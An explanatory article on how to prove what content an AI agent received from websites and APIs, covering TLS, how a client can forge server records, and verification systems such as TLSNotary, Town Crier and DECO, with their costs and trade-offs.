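# Proving What Content an AI Agent Received from Websites and APIs

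## Why a saved web response proves nothing to anyone else

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Many of these actions are requests to other parties' servers, such as opening a web page or calling an API (an interface through which one program queries another). The reply is added to the model's context, the text the model uses to choose its next step. The operator, the party that runs the agent's software, usually keeps a log of these requests and replies. Proving what an agent received means giving someone else, such as a customer, an auditor or a court, evidence about those replies that the operator could not have made up. Researchers began working on this problem in the 2010s, mostly to bring web data into blockchain contracts, and some have since turned to agents.

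Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a ticket if it costs less than 150 dollars. The agent queries a ticket site's API, reads a price of 142 dollars and buys. The site then charges 412 dollars, and the ticket company says the API returned 412 all along. The operator's log shows 142, but the log is a file on the operator's own machine. The operator has a reason to edit it, because if the model misread 412 as 142, the operator may owe the customer the difference. The ticket company also has a reason to lie. A screenshot would not settle the dispute, because anyone can falsify one, as Ritzdorf, Wüst and colleagues noted in *TLS-N* (2018).

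### How a TLS session works

The API uses https, but even a saved copy of the entire encrypted exchange would not let an operator prove to the customer what the API sent. Https relies on TLS (Transport Layer Security), which encrypts and authenticates data between a client, here the agent's software, and a server. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) sets out the current standard. A TLS session has two parts: a handshake, in which the client and server agree on keys, and a record protocol, which uses those keys to protect the data.

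The client opens the handshake with a random value and a key share. For the share, it typically picks a secret number *x* and sends *X* = *g*^*x*, where *g* is a public element of a mathematical group in which nobody knows a practical way to compute *x* from *X*. The server picks its own secret *y* and returns *Y* = *g*^*y*. Each side raises the other's share to its own secret, which gives both the same value, *g*^(*xy*). An eavesdropper sees *X* and *Y* but learns neither the secrets nor the shared value, as *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains.

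The client now shares a secret with another party but does not yet know who that party is. The server sends a certificate, a document in which a certificate authority (an organisation that checks who controls a domain name) ties the site's name to a public key. Anyone can copy a certificate, so the server must also use a digital signature to show that it holds the matching private key. Only the holder of the private key can compute a signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails.

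The server signs a hash of the handshake messages so far, including both key shares. A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a public function computes from data of any size. Nobody can in practice find two inputs with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the full data.

Client and server now derive their session keys from the shared secret and the handshake, one for what the client sends and another for what the server sends. Both sides hold both keys, because the client cannot read the server's records without the key that encrypted them. The data travels in records that carry at most 16,384 bytes of content each. The sender encrypts each record with a function that takes the key, a number that depends on the record's position, the record's header and the content. The function returns ciphertext with an authentication tag, a short value that depends on all four inputs. The receiver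 checks the tag and closes the connection if it does not match, so the agent's software can be sure that nobody on the network changed 412 to 142.

### How the client can forge the server's answer

The tag shows that someone with the key made the record, and both the operator and the server have the key. The operator knows what its own software did, so it can conclude that the record came from the server. The customer doesn't know what the operator's software did, so it can't tell which of the two made the record.

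Forging the record takes a few lines of code. If the site sent a price of 412, the operator can decrypt the saved record, change the price to 142 and re-encrypt it with the same key, position number and header. Both prices have three digits, so the length in the header is still correct. The result is, bit for bit, the record that the server would have sent if the price had been 142, so no test on the record can detect the forgery. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) states the general case that the client can forge arbitrary session data under valid keys. The FAQ of TLSNotary, an open-source project that builds software for proving the content of TLS sessions, calls such forgery trivial.

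The operator does not need to write software to extract the keys. *The SSLKEYLOGFILE Format for TLS* (Thomson, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) describes a text file into which many TLS programs can write their session secrets for debugging, including the secret that protects the server's records. The document warns that anyone who obtains the file can also encrypt data for a live connection, because the same symmetric key encrypts and decrypts. It forbids logging secrets this way in production systems, but a dishonest operator can ignore that rule.

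The ticket company can't prove its version either, because its server holds the same keys and can produce an equally flawless session in which the price is 412.

The server's certificate doesn't prove what the response said either, because the server's signature covers only the handshake. In a normal session, the server signs before the client asks for a price, so the signature can't cover the answer, and TLS has no later step in which the server signs data. Agents that contact the same service repeatedly may not even receive this signature, because a client can resume an earlier session using a secret saved from it. Under the TLS standard edited by Rescorla, the server then sends neither a certificate nor a signature.

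If the operator kept the full handshake and reveals its secret *x*, the customer can still check the site's signature, derive the session keys and conclude that the site's server took part in the session. Some cryptographers would rather remove even this proof. *HDKEM* (2026), a paper on key exchange that both sides can later deny, gives the example of a utility that exchanges operational data with another organisation and has no reason to give it a transferable proof of every session. The paper adds that an application that needs to bind itself to particular messages can sign them inside the encrypted channel. Few people want every exchange they have with a server to become permanent evidence, so in that respect leaving the data unsigned is a reasonable default, though it doesn't help the ticket buyer.

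### What the customer actually needs to know

Even an unforgeable record would settle only part of the dispute, because "the API returned 142" combines several claims. The signed handshake in an ordinary saved session is evidence of which server answered, but the session offers no support for the other claims.

A claim about what the server sent also depends on what the client asked. Ritzdorf and colleagues distinguish proof that a message came from its sender from proof of the whole conversation. In their example, a web service replies "$10" to a query for a share price, and the reply is useless unless one also knows which share the client asked about. The problem is worse in older versions of HTTP, the protocol for web requests, because a response does not identify the request it answers. The 142 dollars might be a child's fare, or the price on another date. Zhang and colleagues point out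 that a dishonest party can also quote a genuine response out of context, so proof that the characters "142" appear somewhere in the reply does not prove that they were the fare.

A saved response also doesn't prove when the agent received it. If the site returned a price of 142 at noon and 412 at 12:05, both parties may be telling the truth about different requests. Responses often include a date, but the operator can rewrite it along with the price.

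The model may also not have read what the server sent. The TLS connection ends at the operator's software, which could have put other text into the context. Even if the model did read the server's response, the price may have been wrong. The site may have sent 142 by mistake or as bait, and no evidence about a session can show that a seat was really on sale at that price. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for checking agents without trusting whoever runs them, assumes that outside services behave as specified.

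### Who might cheat

The agent's operator is the most obvious party to suspect of falsifying a saved response. According to Grigor and colleagues, an operator can swap the model, tamper with inputs, invent or suppress outputs, and show only the results that suit it. They cite cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain, or allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise tokens or authorise salary payments. Common monitoring tools do little to prevent this. *Notarized Agents* (2026) notes that products such as LangSmith and Langfuse collect their records from inside the agent's process, where an operator with an incentive to do so can rewrite them before the agent's owner sees them. The paper calls for records that the operator cannot forge even with full control of the machine, and that the owner can check using public infrastructure and the owner's keys.

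Suppression is harder to deal with than forgery. An operator could query the API ten times, keep only the session that helps its case, and produce a valid proof of it. Grigor and colleagues leave this problem open.

The server's owner can cheat by denying what the server sent or by quoting different prices to different visitors. One of the test applications Zhang and colleagues built addresses the second case by letting a buyer prove the price a shop quoted.

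Methods for proving web content involve other parties, who may also be dishonest. The prover, here the agent or its operator, made the request and wants to show what came back. The verifier takes part in the session while it happens, so that the prover cannot forge the transcript, the full record of requests and responses. If the customer cannot be present, a notary can act as verifier and sign a statement about the session, called an attestation, for the customer to check later. The customer still has to trust the notary, which could sign for a session that never took place. A notary might also try to learn the operator's API keys or prompts.

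### The tools

Besides hashes and signatures, the methods rely on four tools. One is a commitment, a short value that fixes data without revealing it. The simplest kind is a hash of the data combined with a random string called a salt. To open the commitment, its maker reveals the data and the salt, and anyone can recompute the hash to check them. Without a salt, a stranger could find a hidden price by hashing every price from 1 to 1,000 dollars and seeing which one matched. A prover who commits to each piece of a transcript separately can later reveal the fare while keeping the API key hidden, which is called selective disclosure. A commitment alone does not show where the data came from. If the operator had published a commitment to its log on the day of the purchase, it could not have changed the price afterwards, but it could have logged a false price to begin with.

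A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The operator could use one to prove that the fare in a committed transcript was below 150 dollars without revealing the fare, but not to prove that the transcript came from the ticket site.

Multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result together without learning anything about each other's inputs beyond what the result reveals. For example, two parties who each hold one share of a session key can compute an authentication tag without either seeing the whole key.

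An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. It is designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. The processor can also give outsiders a signed attestation of which program the enclave is running.

### Three remedies and how to compare them

Three measures matter when comparing the methods. The first is what the server must do, since a method that needs every website to change its software will cover few websites. The second is what the method reveals and to whom, because agents send passwords and personal data along with their questions. The third is how much time and data the method uses for each request, which can be negligible for one ticket but decisive for an agent that makes thousands of calls.

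One remedy is to have a verifier witness the session. The verifier either holds a share of the session keys, so that the prover never has the whole key while the data arrives, or forwards the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy. Both methods are often sold as zkTLS. Neither requires changes to the server, and well-designed versions hide the content from the verifier. However, TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* stresses that a verifier can't be added after the session ends, so neither method would help with a ticket the agent has already bought. The key-sharing method also transfers a lot of data. For a 1 KB request and a 100 KB response, TLSNotary's FAQ gives an expected upload of about 39 MB.

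A second possibility is to place an enclave in the path. A known program inside it contacts the server, receives the response and signs it, and the customer checks both the signature and the program's identity. The server again needs no change, and this avoids the heavy joint computation, but the customer has to trust the hardware and its maker. The user's privacy depends on the same hardware. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker who breaks the enclave may read the session, including passwords.

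The server can also sign its own response, so the customer needs no witness or special hardware. Ritzdorf and colleagues built signing into TLS and measured an overhead of less than 1.5 milliseconds per request for responses of up to 10 KB. But every site has to install the change, and Zhang and colleagues object that a site that signs also decides which data its users may prove to others, and can refuse. In the ticket dispute, the company would have had to choose, before the dispute, to give its customers evidence they could use against it.

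## 2013 to 2020: the first TLSNotary, Town Crier and DECO

Banks in 2013 did not sign the pages they showed their customers, so a customer who wanted to prove a transfer had the same problem as the ticket buyer. The developers of TLSNotary set out to solve it without the banks' help. *Generating unforgeable evidence for secure communications* (Ji, Rodeheffer and colleagues, 2005), from HP Labs, had already described the central idea, a "digital witness" that takes part in a client's session without seeing its content. The client and the witness jointly compute the authentication tag on a record, also called the message authentication code (MAC), so the client can't make a valid tag alone. The server needs no change.

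### Proving a bank transfer

According to TLSNotary's history of the project, it began in April 2013, when a developer named Dan Smidt posted a proposal on the Bitcoin Talk forum. At the time, most people who wanted bitcoins had to use a centralised exchange or a custodial service. Two strangers could also trade bitcoins directly for a bank transfer, but if the seller denied receiving the money, the buyer had no good proof of payment.

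Bitcoin already let traders lock coins under three keys, any two of which could release them. In a message quoted in the mailing-list thread *Transferring btc-fia…* (2013), Adam Gibson, who worked with Smidt, described an arrangement in which the buyer, the seller and an arbitrator would each hold one key. The arbitrator would settle disputes using a verifiable record of the buyer's session with the bank's website. The developers' first ideas for making this record included running the session on a rented Amazon server that nobody could modify. They later found a better method, withholding part of the session's secrets from the client. Early versions had security flaws, which the developers say they removed in early 2014. They released working software that June and a paper in September.

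The method depended on how TLS 1.0 and 1.1 set up keys with RSA, an older alternative to the Diffie-Hellman exchange described above. The client picked a random value, the premaster secret, and encrypted it with the server's public key so that only the server could decrypt it. Both sides then used it to derive an encryption key and a separate MAC key for each direction. To forge a record from the server, a client needed both keys for the server-to-client direction.

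In TLSNotary, the client and an auditor (later called the verifier) each generated half of the premaster secret. They could send it to the server without either learning the whole, because multiplying two RSA ciphertexts gives the encryption of the product of the two messages. To derive keys, TLS 1.0 and 1.1 split the secret in two, fed one half to a function based on MD5 and the other to a function based on SHA-1, and XORed the outputs. Each party could therefore process its own half, and the auditor could then give the client its output for every key except the server's MAC key.

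In *TLSNotary*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Gibson (2014) explained that the client then sent its request and received the encrypted page, which it could decrypt but not authenticate. The auditor released the missing key material only after the client had committed to the encrypted page by sending its hash. The client could then check the tag. If it was willing to show the page, it passed the page to the auditor, who compared it with the hash.

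To change 412 to 142, the operator in the ticket dispute would have had to alter the encrypted record and attach a new tag before sending the hash, when it did not yet have the key for making tags. By the time it had the key, the hash had already fixed the record.

Gibson was open about the weaknesses and asked readers to look for more. TLSNotary's use of RSA cut the randomness that protected the session against outsiders from 46 bytes to about 21. Only 12 bytes protected the client against the auditor, although the auditor would have had too little time to guess them. The auditor saw the whole page and might be able to use any session cookie (a token that keeps a user logged in) it contained, so Gibson suggested logging out before revealing the page. Each audit covered a single response and, until a version released in 2021, left out the request, so it could not show which question the server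 had answered.

An audit convinced only the auditor, who had to be online at the time. TLSNotary's developers therefore split the auditor's job in two. A "blind" notary server performed every step except the last, and received only the hash, not the page or its encrypted form. It then signed the hash, the key material it had released and the website's public key. The signature confirmed that the client had committed to its encrypted traffic before receiving the key material. The client could keep the signed file for months and show it to anyone who trusted the notary.

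To guard against a dishonest notary, the developers ran the notary on an Amazon server they had configured so that, by their account, even they could not log in. Their browser extension, PageSigner, checked how the server was configured before using it. Users then had to trust Amazon and that check instead of the developers' honesty.

### What TLS 1.2 broke

TLS 1.2 replaced the MD5 and SHA-1 derivation with one based on SHA-256. The new derivation processes the whole secret together, so the client and the auditor could no longer compute their parts separately. TLSNotary stopped working on websites as they dropped the older TLS versions. TLS 1.3 later removed the RSA key exchange as well.

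PageSigner's second version worked with TLS 1.2, but only because the notary generated the session's symmetric keys alone. An attacker who broke into the notary's server and also monitored the client's connection could read the page. The developers thought this unlikely but warned users. In November 2021 a third version went back to sharing the keys, and it also notarized the request. Notarization had usually taken less than 10 seconds, but it now took 30 to 90 seconds and moved 50 to 100 MB of data between the client and the notary.

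### Town Crier: an enclave that fetches the page

An enclave avoids these difficulties because it can run an ordinary TLS client and hold all the keys itself. Zhang, Cecchetti and colleagues (2016) built such a system, *Town Crier*, for smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that cannot fetch web pages. A contract might need a share price to settle a bet, or a flight's status to pay out on an insurance policy.

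The contract's request names a web address, the data to extract and a time window. An ordinary program called the Relay passes the request to the enclave, which runs on Intel's SGX hardware and has no network access of its own. The enclave checks its clock, opens an https connection to the site through the Relay, verifies the site's certificate and downloads the page. It then extracts the data, checks that the time window has not closed, and signs the data together with the request. The Relay carries only encrypted traffic between the enclave and the site, so it can delay or block messages but cannot change them.

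Before relying on the signature, a user needs to know that the signing key belongs to the enclave. When the enclave starts, it generates a key pair, and the processor signs a statement containing the public key and a hash of the enclave's program. The user checks once that the hash matches the published code, and after that only needs to do an ordinary signature check.

Unlike the first TLSNotary, Town Crier signs the request and the time window as well as the answer. SGX measures only the time elapsed since a reference point, so the enclave has to get the date from outside when it starts. A user can check the enclave's clock by having it sign a fresh timestamp.

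In tests with three applications, the system responded in 192 to 1,309 milliseconds, and one machine handled 15 to 65 transactions per second.

All of this depends on Intel's hardware. According to Town Crier's website, users "need only believe that SGX is properly implemented". They must also trust that the published program is correct and that the source site is right. Zhang, Cecchetti and colleagues suggested asking several enclaves and taking the majority answer, in case an attacker compromised one. Majority voting would not protect a password, since one compromised enclave is enough to expose it. The DECO paper cites Foreshadow, a 2018 attack that extracted keys from SGX.

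### DECO's three-party handshake

Fan Zhang and Ari Juels, who had worked on Town Crier, later worked on DECO, which needs no special hardware. As in TLSNotary, the prover commits to the session data before it is able to forge any, but DECO works with the Diffie-Hellman key exchange that newer TLS versions use. It also lets the prover keep most of the page private.

DECO uses elliptic curves, for which cryptographers write the exchange with addition and multiplication instead of powers. A public point *G* on the curve replaces *g*, and a party with secret number *s* publishes the point *s*·*G*. Recovering *s* from that point is impractical.

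The prover opens a normal TLS connection. The server returns its certificate, its share *Y*_S = *s*_S·*G*, and a signature covering the share and the random values from both sides. The prover forwards these to the verifier, and both check the signature. Without the verifier's check, a prover could substitute its own share for the server's and would then know every key.

The verifier then picks a secret *s*_V and sends *s*_V·*G* to the prover. The prover picks its own secret *s*_P, adds the two points and sends the sum to the server as if it were a single client's share. The server multiplies the sum by its own secret, as usual:

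*Z* = *s*_S·(*s*_P·*G* + *s*_V·*G*) = *s*_P·*Y*_S + *s*_V·*Y*_S

The prover can compute the first term on the right and the verifier the second. Each then holds one share of the secret *Z*, but neither knows *Z* itself. The server receives a valid key share and cannot tell that two parties made it.

The two parties next turn these shares into session keys. TLS derives its keys from the *x*-coordinate of *Z*, using many rounds of hashing. The parties can do the hashing with a garbled circuit, a form of MPC that evaluates a computation as a network of logic gates without showing either party the other's inputs. Adding curve points that way would take a large circuit, which Zhang and colleagues estimated at more than 900,000 AND gates, not counting the division that point addition requires.

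DECO therefore does the addition with a different kind of MPC. Its building block takes a number *a* from one party and *b* from the other, and gives the first party *α* and the second *β*, which add up to *a*·*b*. Neither learns the other's input. For the division, the parties hold shares of a denominator *d* and generate shares of a random number *r*. They jointly compute and publish *d*·*r*, which reveals nothing about *d* because *r* is random and secret. Each party then divides its share of *r* by *d*·*r*, and the results add up to *r*/(*d*·*r*) = 1/*d*.

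At the end, each party holds a number, and the two numbers add up to the *x*-coordinate of *Z*. Adding these numbers inside the circuit takes only about 768 AND gates. The circuit then runs the TLS 1.2 key derivation, which takes 779,213 AND gates in its hand-optimised form.

### Sending the request

DECO supports two ciphers, and the choice between them affects what each party receives from the circuit and how the rest of the protocol works.

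CBC-HMAC, an older cipher suite available in TLS 1.2, uses separate keys for encryption and authentication. The prover receives the whole encryption key, and the prover and verifier each hold a share of the MAC key. AES-GCM uses one key for both purposes, so each party can hold only a share of it.

With CBC-HMAC, the prover needs the verifier's help only for the tag on its request. HMAC hashes the key together with the message, then hashes the key together with that result. A request can fill up to 256 hash blocks in each record, which would be slow to hash jointly. SHA-256 processes its input block by block, carrying forward a short internal state, so the two parties jointly process only the first block, which contains the key, and give the resulting state to the prover. The prover can't recover the key from the state, but it can hash the rest of its request alone. The parties then compute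 the second, short hash together, so the joint work is the same for a long request as for a short one.

AES-GCM needs more. AES is a cipher that turns one 16-byte block into another under a key. GCM encrypts each block of a message by combining it with the AES encryption of a counter, so prover and verifier must jointly run AES for every block of the request. The tag has the form

tag = AES(*k*, *IV*) ⊕ (*X*₁·*h*^*m* + *X*₂·*h*^(*m*−1) + … + *X*_*m*·*h*)

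where *k* is the key, *IV* is a value used only once, *X*₁ to *X*_*m* are the blocks that the tag protects, and *h* is the encryption of an all-zero block. The ⊕ sign means combining two values bit by bit. Prover and verifier jointly compute shares of the powers of *h* once per session. Each can then work out its share of the sum alone, which leaves one joint AES computation per tag.

The verifier must never answer twice for the same *IV*. If it did, the prover could add the two answers to cancel the AES term and then solve for *h*.

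The joint work on the request is sometimes unnecessary. If the response shows what the client asked for, as when a share price comes with the company's ticker symbol, the prover can receive the full client-side keys after the handshake and send the request without help. TLS uses different keys for the server's records, so the prover still can't forge the response.

### Committing to the response

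When the encrypted response arrives, the prover sends the verifier the ciphertexts and, in the CBC-HMAC version, its share of the MAC key. The verifier then sends back its own share so the prover can check the tags. The verifier also has the full MAC key, but it can't read the page without the encryption key.

With CBC-HMAC, the ciphertext serves as the commitment, because nobody can in practice find a second set of keys that opens it to a different valid message. With AES-GCM, however, someone who knows the key can find another key under which the same ciphertext and tag decrypt to different text, so a dishonest operator could hand over the genuine record and later "decrypt" it to something else. DECO therefore makes the prover commit to its key share before learning the verifier's, and the prover's later proofs have to use that share.

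The prover can't receive the full key while the session continues, so if it wants to send a second request after reading the first response, it first commits to the tag it received. The two parties then jointly compute what the tag should be, and the verifier stops the session if the two tags differ. Without the commitment, a dishonest prover could use this check to obtain valid tags for records it wrote itself.

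### Revealing part of a response

DECO then uses zero-knowledge proofs, because revealing the encryption key would let the verifier read everything, including passwords and personal data. The prover shows that the ciphertexts decrypt correctly, that it built the request from an agreed template, and that the response satisfies an agreed condition. A template might fix the share and the date but leave a blank for the API key, so the verifier knows what the prover requested without seeing the key.

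Proving all of this about a whole response would be slow. DECO predicts that most users will want only selective disclosure, which it calls selective opening. How well it works depends on the cipher.

A full CBC-HMAC record holds 1,024 blocks of data followed by three blocks containing the tag. To reveal the record without revealing the encryption key, the prover sends the data in plaintext and proves that the last three blocks encrypt a particular tag. This avoids having to prove the encryption of every block. The verifier recomputes the tag from the data using the MAC key it already holds. If the prover had changed the data, the tags would not match.

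The prover needs to prove only one SHA-256 step in zero knowledge to hide a block within a record if the block contains something hard to guess, such as an API key. The verifier sees the internal state of the hash before and after the hidden block, and the prover proves that some block leads from one to the other. If the block contains something guessable, such as a price, the verifier could use those states to try every possibility, so the prover must instead hide everything before or after that point, which can take up to 256 steps.

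With AES-GCM, revealing a small piece of a record takes little computation. The prover shows the AES output that encrypted one block, plus two others that the verifier needs to check the tag, and proves all three correct. This takes three AES computations and one SHA-256 step. Revealing a whole record takes 514 AES computations, by the paper's count.

### A true fragment from the wrong place

Selective opening makes it easy to quote a response out of context, because the prover chooses which fragment to show. Suppose the ticket site returns this JSON, a text format that stores data as named values, called keys and values:

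```
{"route": "GVA-LIS",
 "fares": {"adult": {"price": 412},
           "child": {"price": 142}},
 "remark": "window seat, please"}
```

The operator could reveal `"price": 142` and prove that the server sent those exact characters, but the customer would still be wrong to conclude that the adult fare was 142 dollars.

The operator can also use the remark to cheat if the site repeats text that the client submitted. It could submit `"adult": {"price": 142}` as its remark and then reveal that part of the response. The DECO paper gives the example of a bank customer who posts a message containing `"balance": $5000` to customer service, opens the list of messages in the same session and reveals the text as an account balance. JSON requires a backslash before any quotation mark inside a text value, so the echoed remark should read `\"adult\"`. A verifier who checks for the backslash can detect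 the trick if the site formats its output correctly.

Zhang and colleagues call the missing property context integrity. The format's grammar divides a response into a tree of nested parts, and the verifier specifies which paths through the tree are acceptable. A fragment has context integrity if it is exactly what lies at the end of one of those paths. Here the verifier would accept only the path from `fares` to `adult` to `price`, which leads to 412.

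Parsing an entire response in zero knowledge would take a lot of computation, so DECO uses two-stage parsing. The prover first parses the response locally, without a proof, and reduces it to a shorter string. It then proves in zero knowledge that the shorter string results from applying an agreed rule to the full response, and that the fragment is in the right place within that string. The rule must guarantee that any fragment that passes both checks would also pass a parse of the full response.

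For the ticket site, the rule could be that the short string is the beginning of the response. This works if no key appears twice within the same object, as is normal in JSON. To prove the adult fare, the operator needs only the text through `"adult": {"price": 412}`, which shows that 412 is under `adult`. To use 142 instead, it would have to include the text through the child's fare, and parsing that text would place the price under `child`. The saving depends on the order of the data, because if the adult fare came last, the short string would be nearly the whole response.

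A simpler rule works if a key appears only once anywhere in the response, as `"05. price"` did in responses from the share-price service that the paper used. The prover then needs to show only that the key-value pair occurs somewhere in the response and has the right form.

Hiding parts of a request needs similar care. An operator might show the customer the request `/fares?from=GVA&to=LIS&key=` with the API key hidden. But the hidden text could be `k7Q2&passenger=child`, which would make it a request for a child's fare. DECO prevents this by making the prover show that the hidden text contains neither `&` nor `=`, the characters that separate parameters in a web address.

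These methods rely on facts about each site, such as which keys are unique. Someone has to check those facts before relying on a proof, and again when the site changes its format. That is manageable for one share-price service, but harder for an agent that visits pages nobody has examined.

### What DECO cost

The DECO paper reports tests with the prover and verifier on two rented Amazon servers, each with eight virtual processor cores and 16 GB of memory. In one set-up the servers were in the same region, where a message took about 1 millisecond to travel there and back. In the other they were in Ohio and Oregon, with a round trip of 67 milliseconds. Both set-ups had connections of about 1 gigabit per second. The table shows average times from 50 runs. "Preparation" is work the parties can do before they know which site they will contact, and "online" is work they must do while the session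 is open.

| Step | Same region: online | Same region: preparation | Ohio–Oregon: online | Ohio–Oregon: preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-party handshake, TLS 1.2 | 0.37 s | 1.67 s | 2.85 s | 10.29 s |
| Tag for one record, CBC-HMAC | 0.13 s | 0.16 s | 2.52 s | 3.19 s |
| Request of 256 bytes, AES-GCM | 0.04 s | 0.39 s | 1.21 s | 12.01 s |
| Request of 2 KB, AES-GCM | 0.20 s | 1.48 s | 9.09 s | 18.50 s |

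Between Ohio and Oregon, DECO spends most of its time waiting for messages, because MPC needs many exchanges. Over that distance, the online phase of an AES-GCM request takes almost eight times as long when the request grows from 256 bytes to 2 KB, while the CBC-HMAC time does not depend on the size. DECO integrates the handshake and CBC-HMAC into a working TLS library. It measures AES-GCM separately and expects that integrating it would add little overhead.

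They also built three applications. In the first, two people bet on whether a share will reach a target price by a given date. The winner proves to the verifier that a share-price service's response settles the bet, without revealing the share or the target, and the verifier signs a statement that releases the money. In the second, a student uses a university web page to prove that she is over 18 without revealing her date of birth. In the third, a buyer reveals the item, price and date on an Amazon invoice but hides the name and address, as evidence that a shop charges different people different prices.

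| Application | Cipher | Time to make the proof | Peak memory | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a share price | CBC-HMAC | 12.97 s | 1.78 GB | 861 bytes |
| Proof of age | AES-GCM | 3.67 s | 0.69 GB | 574 bytes |
| Price on an invoice | AES-GCM | 12.68 s | 0.92 GB | 1,722 bytes |

Checking a proof took 0.05 seconds or less. The proof system that made this possible needs a trusted setup, in which someone must honestly generate parameters beforehand for each kind of statement.

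These times were for small amounts of data. The invoice proof revealed 384 bytes (24 AES blocks), and the bet used a 408-byte record. In total, excluding preparation, settling the bet took 13.77 seconds within one region and 18.64 seconds between Ohio and Oregon. Town Crier had run a similar application in about 0.6 seconds. The DECO paper calls the delay reasonable because people were expected to use DECO only occasionally. That expectation would not hold for an agent that makes hundreds of calls for one task.

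### Who has to take part, and what they learn

Like TLSNotary, DECO needs a verifier during the session. A smart contract can't perform MPC, so DECO's designers expected independent services, called oracles, to verify on its behalf. Hacking Distributed's *Liberating web data using DECO, a privacy-preserving oracle protocol* reported that Chainlink, a company that runs a network of oracles, planned a first trial. A contract could ask several oracles and accept the majority's answer. Even if all of them were dishonest, they could not read the hidden parts of the response.

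DECO's security proof covers a prover or a verifier that departs from the protocol in any way, but it assumes that the server is honest. The verifier learns the public part of the request. It also learns which website the prover used, because it has to check the site's certificate. For someone proving a bank balance, the name of the bank may be private too. PECO, a later extension of DECO, was an attempt to hide the server's identity from the verifier.

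DECO lets users export data without the site's permission, which may breach the site's terms of service. Zhang and colleagues saw an advantage in the oracle knowing the site, because it could then refuse requests that might break copyright or contract terms. They expected reputable oracles to publish menus of the sites and statements they support. This weakens one of their arguments against having servers sign data, which was that a site could decide what its users may prove. With menus, the oracle decides instead, although a user refused by one oracle can look for another.

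### The problem of TLS 1.3

DECO's fastest way of sending requests relied on CBC-HMAC, which TLS 1.3 dropped. DECO describes how to adapt its handshake to TLS 1.3 but does not implement the new version. TLS 1.3 encrypts the server's certificate, and decrypting it jointly would take a lot of computation. But because TLS 1.3 derives the handshake keys independently from the data keys, the parties can safely give the prover the handshake keys and let it decrypt the certificate alone. DECO estimates that the key derivation would take about 30 SHA-256 computations, with an expected speed similar to that of TLS 1.2.

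Chan, Cui and Yuen disagreed in *DIDO*, estimating that DECO on TLS 1.3 would take about 77 seconds online between distant machines, while most servers abandon a handshake after 10 to 15 seconds. Their figure comes almost entirely from multiplying the 2.52 seconds that DECO needed for one joint HMAC by the 30 SHA-256 computations. It is probably too high, because most of the 2.52 seconds is spent waiting for messages, and one circuit can perform many hashes without a new wait for each. DECO's own TLS 1.2 handshake, which includes several such hashes, finished in 2.85 seconds. DECO's code was not public, so Chan and colleagues could not check their estimate by running it.

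Their firmer objection was that DECO's method for adding curve points does not support X25519, a curve that TLS 1.3 introduced and that many sites use. Chan and colleagues added support for it and reduced the joint work in the key derivation, and their system retrieved restricted pages from utility companies' websites within 10 seconds. To reach that speed, they let the verifier see the whole response and used building blocks that are secure only if both parties follow the protocol, which a customer can't assume if they suspect the operator of changing a price.

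## 2022 to 2026: TLSNotary rebuilt on multi-party computation

After the slow third version of PageSigner in 2021, TLSNotary's developers rebuilt the software for modern TLS, as one of them, Sinu, described on the Zero Knowledge Podcast. PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, now maintains it. It has two modes. In MPC mode, the prover connects to the server, and the prover and verifier run the TLS client together, each holding a share of the session keys. In proxy mode, which the developers added in 2026, the verifier forwards the traffic between the prover and the server.

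Suppose the ticket agent uses MPC mode to send the site's API a 1 KB request and expects a 2 KB response, the sizes TLSNotary's developers use in many of their benchmarks. The verifier could be the customer's own software or a notary.

### Preparing before the connection opens

A server closes the connection if the client takes too long, so the prover and verifier do as much work as they can before the prover connects. Most of this work is preparing garbled circuits, the form of MPC that DECO also used.

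One party, the garbler, takes a circuit of logic gates for a computation such as AES encryption and assigns each wire two random strings called labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For an AND gate, it encrypts the correct output label under each of the four possible pairs of input labels, shuffles the four results and sends them to the other party, the evaluator. The evaluator holds one label for each input wire, so it can decrypt only one of the four. It uses the resulting label in the next gate and works through the whole circuit this way without learning which bits the labels stand for.

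The evaluator also needs labels for its own inputs. It gets them through oblivious transfer, a protocol in which one party offers two strings and the other receives the one it chooses. The sender doesn't learn which string the receiver took, and the receiver learns nothing about the other one. If the evaluator asked for its labels openly, the garbler would learn the evaluator's inputs. If the garbler sent both labels for each wire, the evaluator could run the circuit on any input it liked.

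TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase* describes a design in which the prover garbles the circuits throughout the session. This prevents a dishonest verifier from tampering with the messages. The verifier obtains only the labels for the true result and can't guess the labels for a false one, so the prover would notice if the verifier returned any others.

The gates are the same whatever the request contains, so the prover can garble them in advance. According to the figures in TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks*, the prover uploads about 30 MB of garbled gates before the TLS handshake begins.

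### Sharing the session key

The handshake works much as it does in DECO and leaves each party with one point on the curve. If the prover's point is (*x*_P, *y*_P) and the verifier's is (*x*_V, *y*_V), the TLS secret is the *x*-coordinate of their sum:

*x* = (*y*_V − *y*_P)² / (*x*_V − *x*_P)² − *x*_P − *x*_V

TLSNotary computes this by converting sums into products and back. One protocol takes a number from each party and gives each a new number, so that the product of the new numbers equals the sum of the old ones. Another protocol does the reverse. The parties first turn *y*_V − *y*_P into a product *A*_P·*A*_V, and *x*_V − *x*_P into a product *B*_P·*B*_V. Each party can then divide and square its own factors on its own, which gives the prover *C*_P = (*A*_P/*B*_P)² and the verifier *C*_V = (*A*_V/*B*_V)². They convert *C*_P·*C*_V back into a sum, *D*_P + *D*_V. The prover's share of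 the secret is *D*_P − *x*_P, and the verifier's is *D*_V − *x*_V. Neither party knows the whole secret.

Next they derive the session keys. TLS 1.2 does this with repeated HMAC computations, each made up of an inner hash and an outer hash that start from the same secret. A garbled circuit gives the prover the starting state for the inner hash and the verifier the starting state for the outer one. For each HMAC, the prover computes the inner hash and sends it to the verifier, who computes the outer hash and returns the result. The parties exchange more messages this way than if they ran every hash inside a garbled circuit, but they upload less data. A final circuit gives each party a share of the encryption keys.

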